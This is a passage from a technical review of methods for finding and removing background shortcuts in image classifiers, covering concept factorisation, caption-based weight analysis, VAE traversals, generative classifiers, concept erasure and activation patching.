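A classifier's mistakes can help show which of many concepts is a shortcut. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start by collecting the images that a trained network assigns to one class, such as "waterbird". They crop patches from these images and record the network's activations after its last ReLU, which are never negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table of activations A, with one row per patch, as

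A ≈ U W<sup>T</sup>,

where U and W also have no negative entries. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. Because concepts can only add to one another and never cancel, they often correspond to visible parts of images. On Waterbirds, ten concepts per class and patches about 50 pixels wide reliably produced at least one concept made up mostly of background.

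The next step uses waterbirds that the network missed (false negatives) and landbirds that it called waterbirds (false positives). For each one, Vitry and colleagues change the activations a in the direction that most reduces the loss L for the correct label:

a′ = a − d ∇L,

where d is the step size. The network's weights stay the same. They set any negative entries of a′ to zero, then compute which concepts are active before and after the step. The bias score of a concept is

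S = ½ (E<sub>FN</sub> + E<sub>FP</sub>),

where E<sub>FN</sub> is the increase in the share of false negatives in which the concept is active, and E<sub>FP</sub> is the decrease in that share among false positives. An invented example with ten images of each kind shows how the score separates two concepts:

| Concept | Active in false negatives, before → after | Active in false positives, before → after | Score |
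|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 → 9 | 9 → 2 | 0.75 |
| Webbed feet | 8 → 10 | 3 → 1 | 0.20 |

The missed waterbirds mostly lack sea, so the correction adds it. They already have webbed feet, so there is little to add.

With two classes and a linear last layer, the step moves every false negative in the same direction, along the difference between the two classes' weights, and every false positive in the opposite direction. It therefore strengthens any feature the classifier uses as evidence for "waterbird", including both the feet and the sea. The feet get a low score only because they were already active in most of the missed birds. If those birds were often too small or blurred for the classifier to detect their feet, a core feature could score like a shortcut.

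Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as biased. On Waterbirds, about four concepts per network passed this threshold, and the patches that most activated them were on average more than 80% background. Across the test images, the mean correlation between a concept being active and the background label was 0.39 for the biased concepts and 0.15 for the others. These averages exclude correlations that were not statistically significant, which made up 2% of those for the biased concepts and 21% for the others, so the difference across all concepts is probably somewhat larger.

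To test whether the network used the flagged concepts, they subtracted them from the activations and rescaled the result to its original length. The control removed the same number of concepts at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, using held-out images with a strong link between label and shortcut to find the concepts:

| Training data | Unchanged network | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
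|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST, colour usually matches the digit | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Colored MNIST, colour unrelated to the digit | 88.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network relied on these concepts, because removing random ones did not help. Worst-group accuracy is still far below the roughly 91 to 93% reached in studies that refitted the last layer on balanced groups, though those studies used larger networks that were more accurate to begin with. The CelebA concepts showed features such as hair texture and eye make-up, and their mean correlation with the gender label was only 0.16. Removing them still helped, so the network's shortcut may not match the label that people gave it.

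On Colored MNIST, removal did harm even where colour was a shortcut. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape share directions there, so subtracting one damages the other. The last row matters more for a search, because those networks had no colour shortcut, yet on average one or two concepts passed the threshold, and removing them lowered accuracy. Vitry and colleagues note that none of these concepts scored above 0.7, but they chose the threshold of 0.55 by comparing scores with known shortcuts, which isn't possible when searching for an unknown one.

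The method also needs correct class labels for the held-out images and enough mistakes to analyse. A network may make too few mistakes on these images, even if it would fail badly on others.

### Reading the classifier's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, examine the classifier's weights, so they don't need it to make mistakes. Their method, BEE, trains a linear classifier on an encoder such as CLIP that represents images and text in the same space. Each class's weights start as the text vector of the class name, such as "fire truck". Training on labelled photographs then moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the label, including things that often appear beside fire trucks.

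To name those things, BEE compares the trained weights with the text vectors of many candidate concepts. A captioning program describes the training images, and another program extracts keywords from the captions. A language model and the WordNet hierarchy then remove words that refer to any of the classes. The score of a remaining concept c for class k is

s = w<sub>k</sub> · c − min<sub>j</sub> (w<sub>j</sub> · c),

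where w<sub>k</sub> is the trained weight vector of class k and the minimum is over all classes. A concept ranks high if it is similar to one class and dissimilar to at least one other. For each class, BEE keeps the concepts before the point where the ranked scores level off.

One concept it found for "fire truck" in ImageNet was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised every peafowl without firemen but only 5.3% of those with them. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen as "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck. Adding firemen may also have made the birds smaller or less central, which could explain some missed peafowl but not why nearly all the wrong answers were "fire truck".

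Other networks trained on ImageNet made similar errors to varying degrees. On the pictures with firemen, accuracy was 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and 81.5% for a Swin transformer. Since these networks do not use CLIP's representation, the association probably comes from ImageNet's photographs. The score cannot show this because it is calculated from the final weights, not from how much training changed them. A concept that CLIP already linked to the class name would rank high even if training had not strengthened the link.

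On Waterbirds, BEE listed "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. It can do this even when no training image shows a bird against the other class's usual background. When Păduraru and colleagues removed such images from the training set, a linear classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%, and group DRO, which needs examples from the rare groups, did no better. They then added a penalty that pushed both classes' weights to be equally similar to each concept BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy rose to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used random unrelated concepts.

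BEE can only find a shortcut that the captions mention. A captioning program is likely to mention firemen but not the traces of compression that Stojnić and colleagues found in image encoders.

### Images that share a wrong answer

*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), needs no names for the shortcuts. If a network calls both a gull on a lake and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", the two images may share whatever produced the answer. The method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each representation v onto the space they span:

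s = A(A<sup>T</sup>A)<sup>−1</sup>A<sup>T</sup> v.

It trains A so that the network's last layer makes the same prediction for the projection s as for the full representation v, while s stays close to v. The training uses images that the network assigned to a class, whether correctly or not. The projections are called "prediction shortcuts". Zheng and colleagues then refit the last layer to classify the full representations correctly but perform poorly on the projections.

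Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 80.3% to 90.8%. But refitting the last layer on the same held-out images with only bird-type labels reached 90.3%, so the projections can account for little of the gain there. The advantage was larger on CelebA, where *ShortcutProbe* reached 83.4% and the best competing method reached 77.8%.

These results do not show that the learned directions represent a shortcut. If the space spanned by A includes the last layer's weight vectors, every projection receives the same scores as the original representation. The projection then meets the paper's definition of a prediction shortcut, although it contains everything the classifier uses, including the bird. Keeping A small and s close to v does not rule this out. In a test on chest X-rays, even a random, untrained set of directions gave some improvement over using none. *ShortcutProbe* may therefore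 be more useful for repairing a classifier than for finding out what was wrong with it.

### Removing one image patch at a time

Another approach is to find which parts of an image matter to the prediction. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the fact that a vision transformer can process an image with some patches missing. The researcher leaves out a patch's vector, called a token, so the network has no filled-in patch to react to.

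One method removes each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and records how much the probability of the correct class drops. It then compares the drops for tokens outside a hand-drawn box around the object with the drops for tokens inside it. One index divides the largest drop outside the box by the largest drop inside, and the other divides the average drop outside by the average drop inside. An index above 1 suggests that the surroundings matter more than the object.

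Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet's validation images, leaving out those where the box filled almost the whole image. They tested three transformers with the same architecture. One learned from labels. The other two first learned without labels, DINO by matching altered copies of the same image and MAE by reconstructing missing patches.

| Training method | Largest drop, all models correct | Average drop, all models correct | Largest drop, at least one wrong | Average drop, at least one wrong |
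|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

DINO had the lowest values throughout, so the training method seems to affect how much a transformer uses the surroundings. Kang and colleagues also conclude that harder images involve more spurious features. The largest drops support this, but the average drops suggest the opposite for two of the three models.

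The indices also differ for small objects. For the model trained with labels, on images that all three models classified correctly, the index based on largest drops fell from 0.88 for the smallest objects to 0.51 for the largest, while the average-based index rose from 0.37 to 0.64. The number of tokens may explain part of the fall. When the object covers 20 tokens and the surroundings 176, the largest drop in the surroundings will tend to be bigger just because there are more drops there.

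Removing tokens one at a time is also a poor way to detect a broad background. If 100 patches show the sea, removing one leaves 99, and the prediction may barely change even if the model depends heavily on the sea. The method is better at finding small, isolated cues, and it found watermarks that influenced the prediction.

The boxes are a kind of label, because they mark where the background begins, though not what it shows. They also cause false alarms. "Space bar" had one of the highest indices, but its photographs look almost the same as those of "typewriter keyboard", except that the box surrounds only the bar. A model that relies on the rest of the keyboard is not really using a background shortcut.

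### Unknown shortcuts and the judgement of what is spurious

Most of these tests used shortcuts that the researchers already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues addressed the harder case of unknown shortcuts in a 2022 conference paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. Researchers compute post hoc explanations, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction, after training. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the results of this paper and an earlier one by Adebayo and others as mixed. Kang and colleagues point to related work in which some heat-map methods produced plausible pictures even for networks with random weights.

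A researcher who suspects that a network uses water to recognize ducks can check whether a heat map highlights the water. Without that suspicion, the researcher may see a highlight that covers a duck and some of the lake, and conclude that the network relies on the duck. The students who looked at explanations of the wolf and husky classifier had an easier task, because the explanations highlighted snow, which is easy to name.

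The searches by Neuhaus and colleagues and by Păduraru and colleagues are the best evidence that unexpected shortcuts can be found. Both groups identified specific candidates, such as graffiti and firemen, and then tested them on new images. Without this test, a candidate is only a hypothesis about the network. Neither group can know how many shortcuts it missed, because nobody has a complete list for ImageNet. False alarms are easier to measure because researchers can run the search on a network trained without a shortcut, as Vitry and colleagues did with Colored MNIST.

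Finding a candidate does not establish whether it is spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues had two people decide, and the second rejected 15 of the 337 components that the first had marked. ConceptScope uses CLIP for this decision, and BEE uses a language model and WordNet. These automatic methods require less human work but provide no better information about what a label is supposed to mean. For example, BEE's list for waterbirds includes "swimming", which is arguably part of what makes a bird a waterbird.

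BEE's filter can also hide real shortcuts. It removes every concept that refers to any class, and ImageNet's classes include "lakeside" and "alp". If a classifier used the shore behind ducks to recognise them, the filter might discard the shore concept before BEE compared it with the weights for any duck class.

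## Experiments on the latent codes of generative models

The photographs that activate a direction most strongly may not show whether it represents the object or the background. If the model can redraw an image from its code, a researcher can also test this by changing one number in the code, having the model redraw the image, and looking at what changed.

### Variational autoencoders

The usual model for this test is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder computes a mean μ<sub>j</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>j</sub> for each coordinate j of the code. During training, the model draws each coordinate at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder redraws the image from the result. The loss is

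(reconstruction error) + β · ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> (μ<sub>j</sub>² + σ<sub>j</sub>² − 1 − ln σ<sub>j</sub>²).

The second term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a coordinate that has this distribution for every image, but such a coordinate carries no information about the image. A coordinate that records something precisely is penalized. If σ<sub>j</sub> is 0.1 and the means vary across the dataset with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.99, the average penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. With β at 1.75, this coordinate is worth keeping only if it lowers the average reconstruction error by more than 4.0.

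A higher β therefore makes the code more compact. Values above 1 often separate different properties, such as colour and shape, into different coordinates, which researchers call disentanglement. If β is too high, the code holds too little information and the properties mix again.

After training, the researcher encodes a photograph, moves one coordinate of the code from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result at each step. The resulting series of pictures is called a latent traversal.

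### Ranking coordinates by their link to the label

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) used traversals to search datasets for shortcuts. They ranked the coordinates in two ways. The first compared a coordinate's values in two classes by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values in one class would have to move to match those in the other. The second fitted a linear classifier to the frozen code and added up the sizes of the weights on each coordinate. A person then looked at the traversals of the top-ranked coordinates and judged whether each showed a shortcut.

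| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Colored MNIST | Digit group | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Chest X-rays | COVID-19 | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemons | Quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Speech, drawn as spectrograms | Real or faked | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

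The lemon shortcut was apparently new. Bad lemons mostly appeared in close-ups and good ones in photographs from further away. In every dataset, a person who checked the top three coordinates would have found the shortcut. But most of these shortcuts were already known. Every dataset also contained one, so the results do not show how often the method raises false alarms.

Traversals can reveal properties that heat maps miss. For an ordinary hair-colour classifier, heat maps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which seem reasonable regions for it to use. The traversal showed a face changing from one gender to the other, and gender has no single location in a portrait for a heat map to highlight.

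Core features also differ between classes, so a high rank does not by itself indicate a shortcut. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) nevertheless assume in *Shortcut Invariance* that shortcut coordinates correlate more strongly with the label than core coordinates do. While training a classifier on the code, they add noise to each coordinate in proportion to its correlation with the label, which pushes the classifier to rely on less correlated coordinates. This works well on Colored MNIST, where deliberately wrong labels weaken the digit's correlation with the label. When colour matched the label in every training image and the relationship was reversed in testing, their method scored 70.3% and standard training scored 0%.

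The assumption looks doubtful on Waterbirds. Bird type is the label, so a coordinate that recorded it perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with the label and receive the most noise. In an experiment without conflicting training images, the method raised worst-group accuracy only from 23.9% to 31.0%. Pal and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of separating out a complex background when the VAE learns directly from pixels.

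Like ConceptScope, the ranking by Müller and colleagues describes the dataset, not any particular classifier. A researcher could test whether a classifier trained on the same X-rays uses the patient's position by giving it the redrawn pictures and checking whether its answer changes as the coordinate changes. The baseline should be the picture redrawn with no coordinate changed, because the VAE's blur could change the answer by itself.

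### Why a coordinate can mix bird and scene

The VAE's penalty treats the coordinates as independent, but bird type and scene are strongly linked in Waterbirds. If one coordinate recorded only the bird type and another only the scene, the model would treat bird type and scene as independent and predict about 825 waterbirds on land in the training set, which has only 56. A model whose coordinates mix bird and scene can fit the data better.

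In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, when properties are linked in the data, a model with independent coordinates can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates mix those properties. The 4,260 models they trained showed the same problem in practice. In one set of computer-drawn scenes, object size was strongly linked to viewing angle. Even in the best-separated of 180 models, two coordinates each changed both size and angle. One followed the usual combination of the two, and the other followed departures from it.

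In Waterbirds, a person could easily misread the first kind of coordinate. It might run from a landbird in a forest to a waterbird on a lake, and someone who noticed mainly the trees and the water might call it "background". Müller and colleagues saw something similar in the X-rays, where the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position. They argue that a person can still spot the shortcut in such a traversal, which seems right, but changing the coordinate would not isolate the shortcut's effect.

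Independent properties do not guarantee separation either. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that unsupervised separation is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, two independent standard normal coordinates are still independent and standard normal after a 45-degree rotation. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images, but each coordinate now mixes two properties. Labels can resolve this ambiguity, as in the supervised splitting of a code by Darbinyan and colleagues. Träuble and colleagues found that a small number of labels was enough to correct a trained model, and that pairs of images differing in only a few properties could help during training.

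### What the reconstruction leaves out

A cue can also be missing from the code. Reconstruction error is measured over all pixels, so a model lowers it fastest by getting large areas like sky and water roughly right. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, show that reconstruction can be poorly aligned with recognition. They trained classifiers on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, keeping only some of the directions along which the pixels vary. Accuracy was 45% with the highest-variance directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20%. The mismatch between reconstruction and recognition was much smaller for images without backgrounds.

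VAEs are therefore better suited to finding broad backgrounds than small cues. They may even exaggerate the importance of the background, because if the code barely records the bird, a classifier fitted to it has to rely mostly on the scene. A small watermark could disappear from both the code and the traversals while an image classifier still used it. Small cues can survive if they are vivid, however. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) added a blue 10-by-10-pixel square to 90% of the portraits of blond people, trained a VAE without labels, and fitted a classifier to its code. When the square appeared only on people who were not blond, the classifier was right 9.9% of the time, so the code must have recorded the square.

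### Gathering the shortcut in one part of the code

Chroma-VAE uses labels to control which part of the latent code holds the shortcut. It splits the code into two parts, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>. The decoder receives both, but a classifier trained at the same time receives only z<sub>1</sub>. If the shortcut is the simplest information that predicts the label, z<sub>1</sub> should encode it and z<sub>2</sub> should encode the rest of the image. The researcher then discards this classifier, freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on z<sub>2</sub>.

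To check the split, Yang and colleagues kept one part of an image's code, filled the other with random numbers and decoded the result. When they kept z<sub>1</sub> from a portrait with a blue square, every decoded picture had the square, but the faces and hair colours varied. When they kept z<sub>2</sub>, the pictures closely resembled the original person, but only some had the square. These partial reconstructions test each part as a whole, so no single coordinate needs to have a clear meaning.

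The table compares standard training with Chroma-VAE. The first row gives accuracy (%) when the usual link between colour and label is reversed, and the other rows give worst-group accuracy (%). The Waterbirds row comes from Pal and colleagues.

| Task and shortcut | Conflicting images in training | Standard | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 10% | 17.8 | 72.4 |
| Blond hair, gender | None | 29.4 | 54.4 |
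| Clothing, attached digit | None | 0.6 | 73.8 |
| Pneumonia, traces of the X-ray machine | 10% | 10.3 | 57.8 |
| Waterbirds, background | None | 23.9 | 11.2 |

The result for digits is close to the 75% maximum that the wrong labels allow. The pneumonia result is less impressive than it looks, because average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. The new classifier therefore did only a little better than guessing, both on average and in its worst group.

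Yang and colleagues expected difficulty with Waterbirds because a whole background may contain too much information to fit in a small part of the code. But a strong preference for the more common class, rather than reliance on the background, could explain much of the classifier's 11.2% worst-group accuracy. Always answering "landbird" would score 78% on average and 0% on the worst group, while a classifier that used only the background would average 50%. The classifier averaged 70.5%.

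The success on other tasks depends partly on the final classifier. For the digits, the best was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the images with the most similar codes. Pal and colleagues report that most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces it. They explain this by the scale of the coordinates. Suppose z<sub>2</sub> records the digit as 1 or −1 and the colour as 0.1 or −0.1. Changing the digit moves the code by 2 and changing the colour moves it by only 0.2, so the nearest neighbours mostly share the digit. But the colour is still perfectly decodable from z<sub>2</sub>, and logistic regression can use it by giving it a weight ten times as large as the digit's.

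Raising β lowered accuracy on the digits, from 72.4% at β = 1 to 62.8% at β = 10 and 49.4% at β = 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because colour and digit are both linked to the label, and therefore to each other. Träuble and colleagues found mixed coordinates in that situation.

### Generative classifiers

A generative model can also classify images directly. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of image x given label y, and chooses the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y), whereas an ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image.

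Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. To classify a bird, they added noise to a compressed version of the photograph and had the model predict the noise, once with the label "landbird" and once with "waterbird". They repeated this with 100 samples of noise and chose the label with the smaller average error.

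On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. Accuracy on test images with the usual link between bird and scene was also higher, at 96.8% against 88.8%. All the classifiers started from random weights, which helps explain why standard training did much worse here than in studies with pretrained networks.

The proposed reason is that generative training avoids gradient starvation. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird after it has learned the background. Li and colleagues found support for this in a text dataset, where the training signal from the majority examples soon vanished for an ordinary classifier but not for the generative one. Training an ordinary classifier to model the text as well did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the added task and 35.7% without it, compared with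 61.4% for the generative classifier.

Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from the pretrained VAE that compressed the photographs. With a simple compression method fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still almost 30 points above standard training but much lower than the 79.4% reached with the VAE. Among the ordinary classifiers, worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on ordinary test images, and the generative classifier followed the same trend. It may have done better mainly because it recognised birds better, much as a more accurate bird reading improves accuracy on the conflict groups in the two-cue calculation.

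Generative classifiers do not avoid every shortcut. In a simulation, one ignored a shortcut that was right 90% of the time when the core feature varied little within each class. When the core feature was noisier, it did worse than an ordinary classifier on both typical and conflicting examples. Yang and colleagues also tested a generative classifier on the portraits with blue squares, and it scored only 4.0% when the squares switched classes. The two results are compatible if these classifiers rely most on whichever cue is most consistent. In training, every portrait with a square showed a blond person, whereas the Waterbirds background does not match the bird in 5% of images. The methods are also slow, and Li and colleagues say that classifying images with them takes an impractical amount of computation.

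### Redrawing the representation of a frozen encoder

Traversing a VAE's latent code shows only what that VAE encodes. To examine another encoder, a researcher can freeze it and train a decoder to generate images from its representations. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) did this with a diffusion model in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. A diffusion model can generate many different images from one representation, and the representation probably encodes the features that stay the same across them and not those that vary.

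Pictures decoded from the representations kept more background detail when the encoder was trained without labels. This agrees with the theory that self-supervised training often preserves information about the scene. But the decoder also learns what usually appears in photographs. If nearly every cow in its training photographs stands on grass, it may draw grass from a representation that records only the cow. Grass behind every decoded cow is therefore weaker evidence that the representation records the background than an unusual background reproduced correctly from the original photograph.

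Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use such a decoder to test classifiers. Their method, DiDAE, makes counterfactual images, which show how a photograph might have looked with one property changed. It moves the photograph's representation along a direction from a sparse autoencoder, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. The decoder then redraws the photograph, using stored noise to preserve details that the representation does not determine.

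DiDAE counts prediction changes at three stages. A "latent flip" occurs when the edit changes the prediction of a linear approximation to the classifier. An "ambient flip" occurs when the redrawn image changes the prediction of the real classifier. To verify the flip, DiDAE encodes the redrawn image and checks that the intended property moved in the intended direction.

In one test, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs chosen so that water jets revealed the class. The water-jet direction had 444 latent flips, 109 ambient flips and 92 verified flips, the most of any direction. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" had 309 latent flips but only 4 verified ones. A ranking based on the representation alone would have put it second.

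For a classifier of crocodiles and lizards, the method also found background changes, with some of the top directions replacing the rocks behind a lizard with grass. Bender and colleagues then trained the classifier further on images in which only the context had changed, keeping the original labels. Average accuracy across the groups rose from 57% to 64%, which is evidence that the context had been causing errors.

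*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) describes another way to make counterfactuals, using a generator with separate parts for an object's shape, its texture and the background. Each part can receive a different class label. This design avoids the search for a coordinate that controls the background, but the images come from the generator's own code and do not show how another encoder stores the scene.

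Counterfactual images test reliance more directly than a traversal that only a person inspects, because they show how the classifier itself responds, but they are less controlled than pasting the same object onto a new background. DiDAE checks that the intended property changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. In a test with freight and passenger cars, moving along the direction named "tracks" often redrew the whole scene and left no car. The classifier labeled the empty tracks as a freight car, which is a real error but does not measure how much the tracks matter when a car is present.

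## Interventions inside the network: does the classifier use the background it encodes?

Editing a photograph can show that a classifier's answer depends on the background, but not which of the network's internal numbers are responsible. To find out, a researcher can instead change the network's representation of the photograph partway through the computation, either by erasure, which removes background information, or by replacement, which copies in numbers that the same network computed for a picture with a different background.

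### Erasing a direction

Suppose a vector w points in the direction in which the representation moves when the scene changes. Erasure subtracts the part of each representation x that lies along w:

x′ = x − w (w · x) / (w · w).

In the invented example below, changing the scene from forest to lake adds (2, 2) to the vector, and changing the bird from landbird to waterbird adds (2, 0). The waterbird on a lake has the vector (4, 2). With w = (1, 1), w · x is 6 and w · w is 2, so erasure subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1).

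| Image | Representation | Erase (1, 1) | Erase (0, 1) | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, forest | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Landbird, lake | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Waterbird, forest | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Waterbird, lake | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |

Erasing (1, 1) gives each bird the same vector in both scenes but moves the two birds closer together. In practice the researcher has to estimate w, usually from a probe. The maximum-margin scene probe for these four images uses only the second entry, so its direction is (0, 1). Erasing that direction leaves only the first entry, which is 0 or 2 for forests and 2 or 4 for lakes, so a new probe can still classify the scene correctly in three of the four images. Iterative null-space projection would therefore run a second round and delete the first entry too, removing the information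 that distinguishes the birds.

The trouble is that the direction that best identifies the scene, (0, 1), is not the direction in which the scene moves the vector, (1, 1). Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, takes both into account. For a concept with two values it computes

x′ = x − δ (δ<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ)) / (δ<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> δ),

where μ is the average representation, δ is the average lake vector minus the average forest vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction measures how lake-like an image is, and the formula moves the vector back along δ by that amount. In the example, this means subtracting 1 from the second entry and then subtracting the result from both entries. Afterwards lakes and forests have the same average, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores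 the representation. The birds are as far apart as they were at the start.

To test whether a classifier relies on the scene, the researcher erases the scene from the representation and checks the classifier's output. Vitry and colleagues similarly subtracted the concepts that their gradient method had flagged. In the table, a classifier that uses only the first entry, with a cut-off of 2, can't classify the two conflicting images. After LEACE erases the scene, the same classifier gets all four images right, so the scene had been affecting its output.

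Erasure can also make a classifier depend on the scene when it did not before, as in the earlier example of removing a concept with a probe. A researcher could mistake the resulting change in output for evidence that the classifier already relied on the scene. LEACE can cause this problem when it is fitted to unbalanced images. Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each appear in the matching scene. LEACE then moves vectors along (3.8, 2) instead of (2, 2), because lake pictures mostly contain waterbirds. Before the erasure, a classifier that subtracts the second entry from the first, with a cut-off of 1, gets 2 for a waterbird in either scene. After it, the result is 0.1 above the cut-off for a waterbird over water and 1.9 above it for a waterbird over land.

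A well-fitted linear eraser can still leave the scene available to later layers. In the earlier example, only the sign of the product of two entries identifies the scene, and forests and lakes already have the same average. LEACE therefore changes nothing, but a later nonlinear layer can still distinguish the scenes.

### Swapping states between two runs

Activation patching replaces internal vectors without requiring a direction. The researcher runs the network on two versions of a picture and saves the internal vectors from both runs. She then copies some vectors from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers finish the computation.

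Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared activation patching with linear probes in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network computes a vector for each image patch and an extra vector, the class token, which its last layer uses to produce the answer. The network answered 2 for a picture of a square and a rectangle, and 1 for a copy showing only the square.

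Copying the rectangle's vectors into the run without a rectangle changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the vector of the square had the same effect, although the square was in both pictures. The square's vector must by then have contained information about the rest of the picture. The probes gave a different impression of which vectors mattered:

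| Vector | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Swap changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present in both pictures | Middle | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object present in both pictures | Final | Above 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| Class token | Final | Above 90% | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that information still flows from the objects to the class token in the middle layers, so a change to the objects affects the answer and a change to the class token is overwritten. They suggest that this flow has stopped by the final layers.

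The pattern held for 20 pairs of pictures, all in one trained network. The weaker half of the finding is that some vectors affect the answer even though the count can't be decoded from them, because a probe had to give the exact count from 1 to 10, while a swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A vector that encodes only "more than one object" could fail the probe and still change the answer. Consistent with this, in a picture with three objects, copying the rectangle's vector raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

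The reverse case, in which a probe can decode information from vectors the network doesn't use, is clearer and matters more for backgrounds. For example, a scene probe fitted to a transformer's final patch vectors could score well even though nothing later in the network uses those vectors.

### Following the background through the layers

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used replacement to trace backgrounds through a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer. They trained the networks on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains composite images of urban and country cars with two shortcuts, a background and a second object, each of which matches the type of car in 95% of the training images.

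For each image, they made a reference picture that kept the bird or car and replaced the background with one of the opposite kind. They handled the second object in UrbanCars by removing it. They kept only the pairs in which the change lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, about half of them. The results therefore apply only to images on which the shortcut matters.

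At each layer, let h<sup>+</sup> be the state in the original run and h<sup>−</sup> the state in the reference run. A mask M is 1 at the positions of the background and 0 elsewhere. The swapped state is

h<sub>swap</sub> = (1 − M) h<sup>+</sup> + M h<sup>−</sup>,

so the background's positions come from the reference run and the bird's positions from the original.

Wang and Lu then measure two things. Locality is the share of the difference between the runs that lies at the background's own positions:

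L = Σ<sub>u</sub> M(u) a(u) / Σ<sub>u</sub> a(u), with a(u) = ‖h<sup>+</sup>(u) − h<sup>−</sup>(u)‖,

where u runs over all positions, including the class token in the transformer. If the differences add up to 8 at the background's positions and 2 elsewhere, locality is 0.8.

Withdrawability is the share of the background's effect on the answer that the swap reverses:

W = (z − z<sub>swap</sub>) / (z − z<sub>ref</sub>).

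Here z is the score of the originally predicted class, z<sub>swap</sub> is its score after the swap, and z<sub>ref</sub> is its score for the reference picture. If "waterbird" scores 5 over a lake and 1 over a forest, a swap that lowers the score to 2 gives a withdrawability of 0.75, while one that lowers it only to 4.6 gives 0.1.

They count locality as lost when it stays at or below half its starting value for two layers in a row. They say lock-in has occurred when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. The table gives the results, with depth as a percentage of the network. The last column compares worst-group accuracy for corrections made before and after lock-in.

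| Dataset and network | Locality lost first (%) | Lock-in occurs (%) | Median depth of lock-in (%) | Advantage of earlier correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7 | 90.8 | 61 | 7.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 57 | 8.6 |
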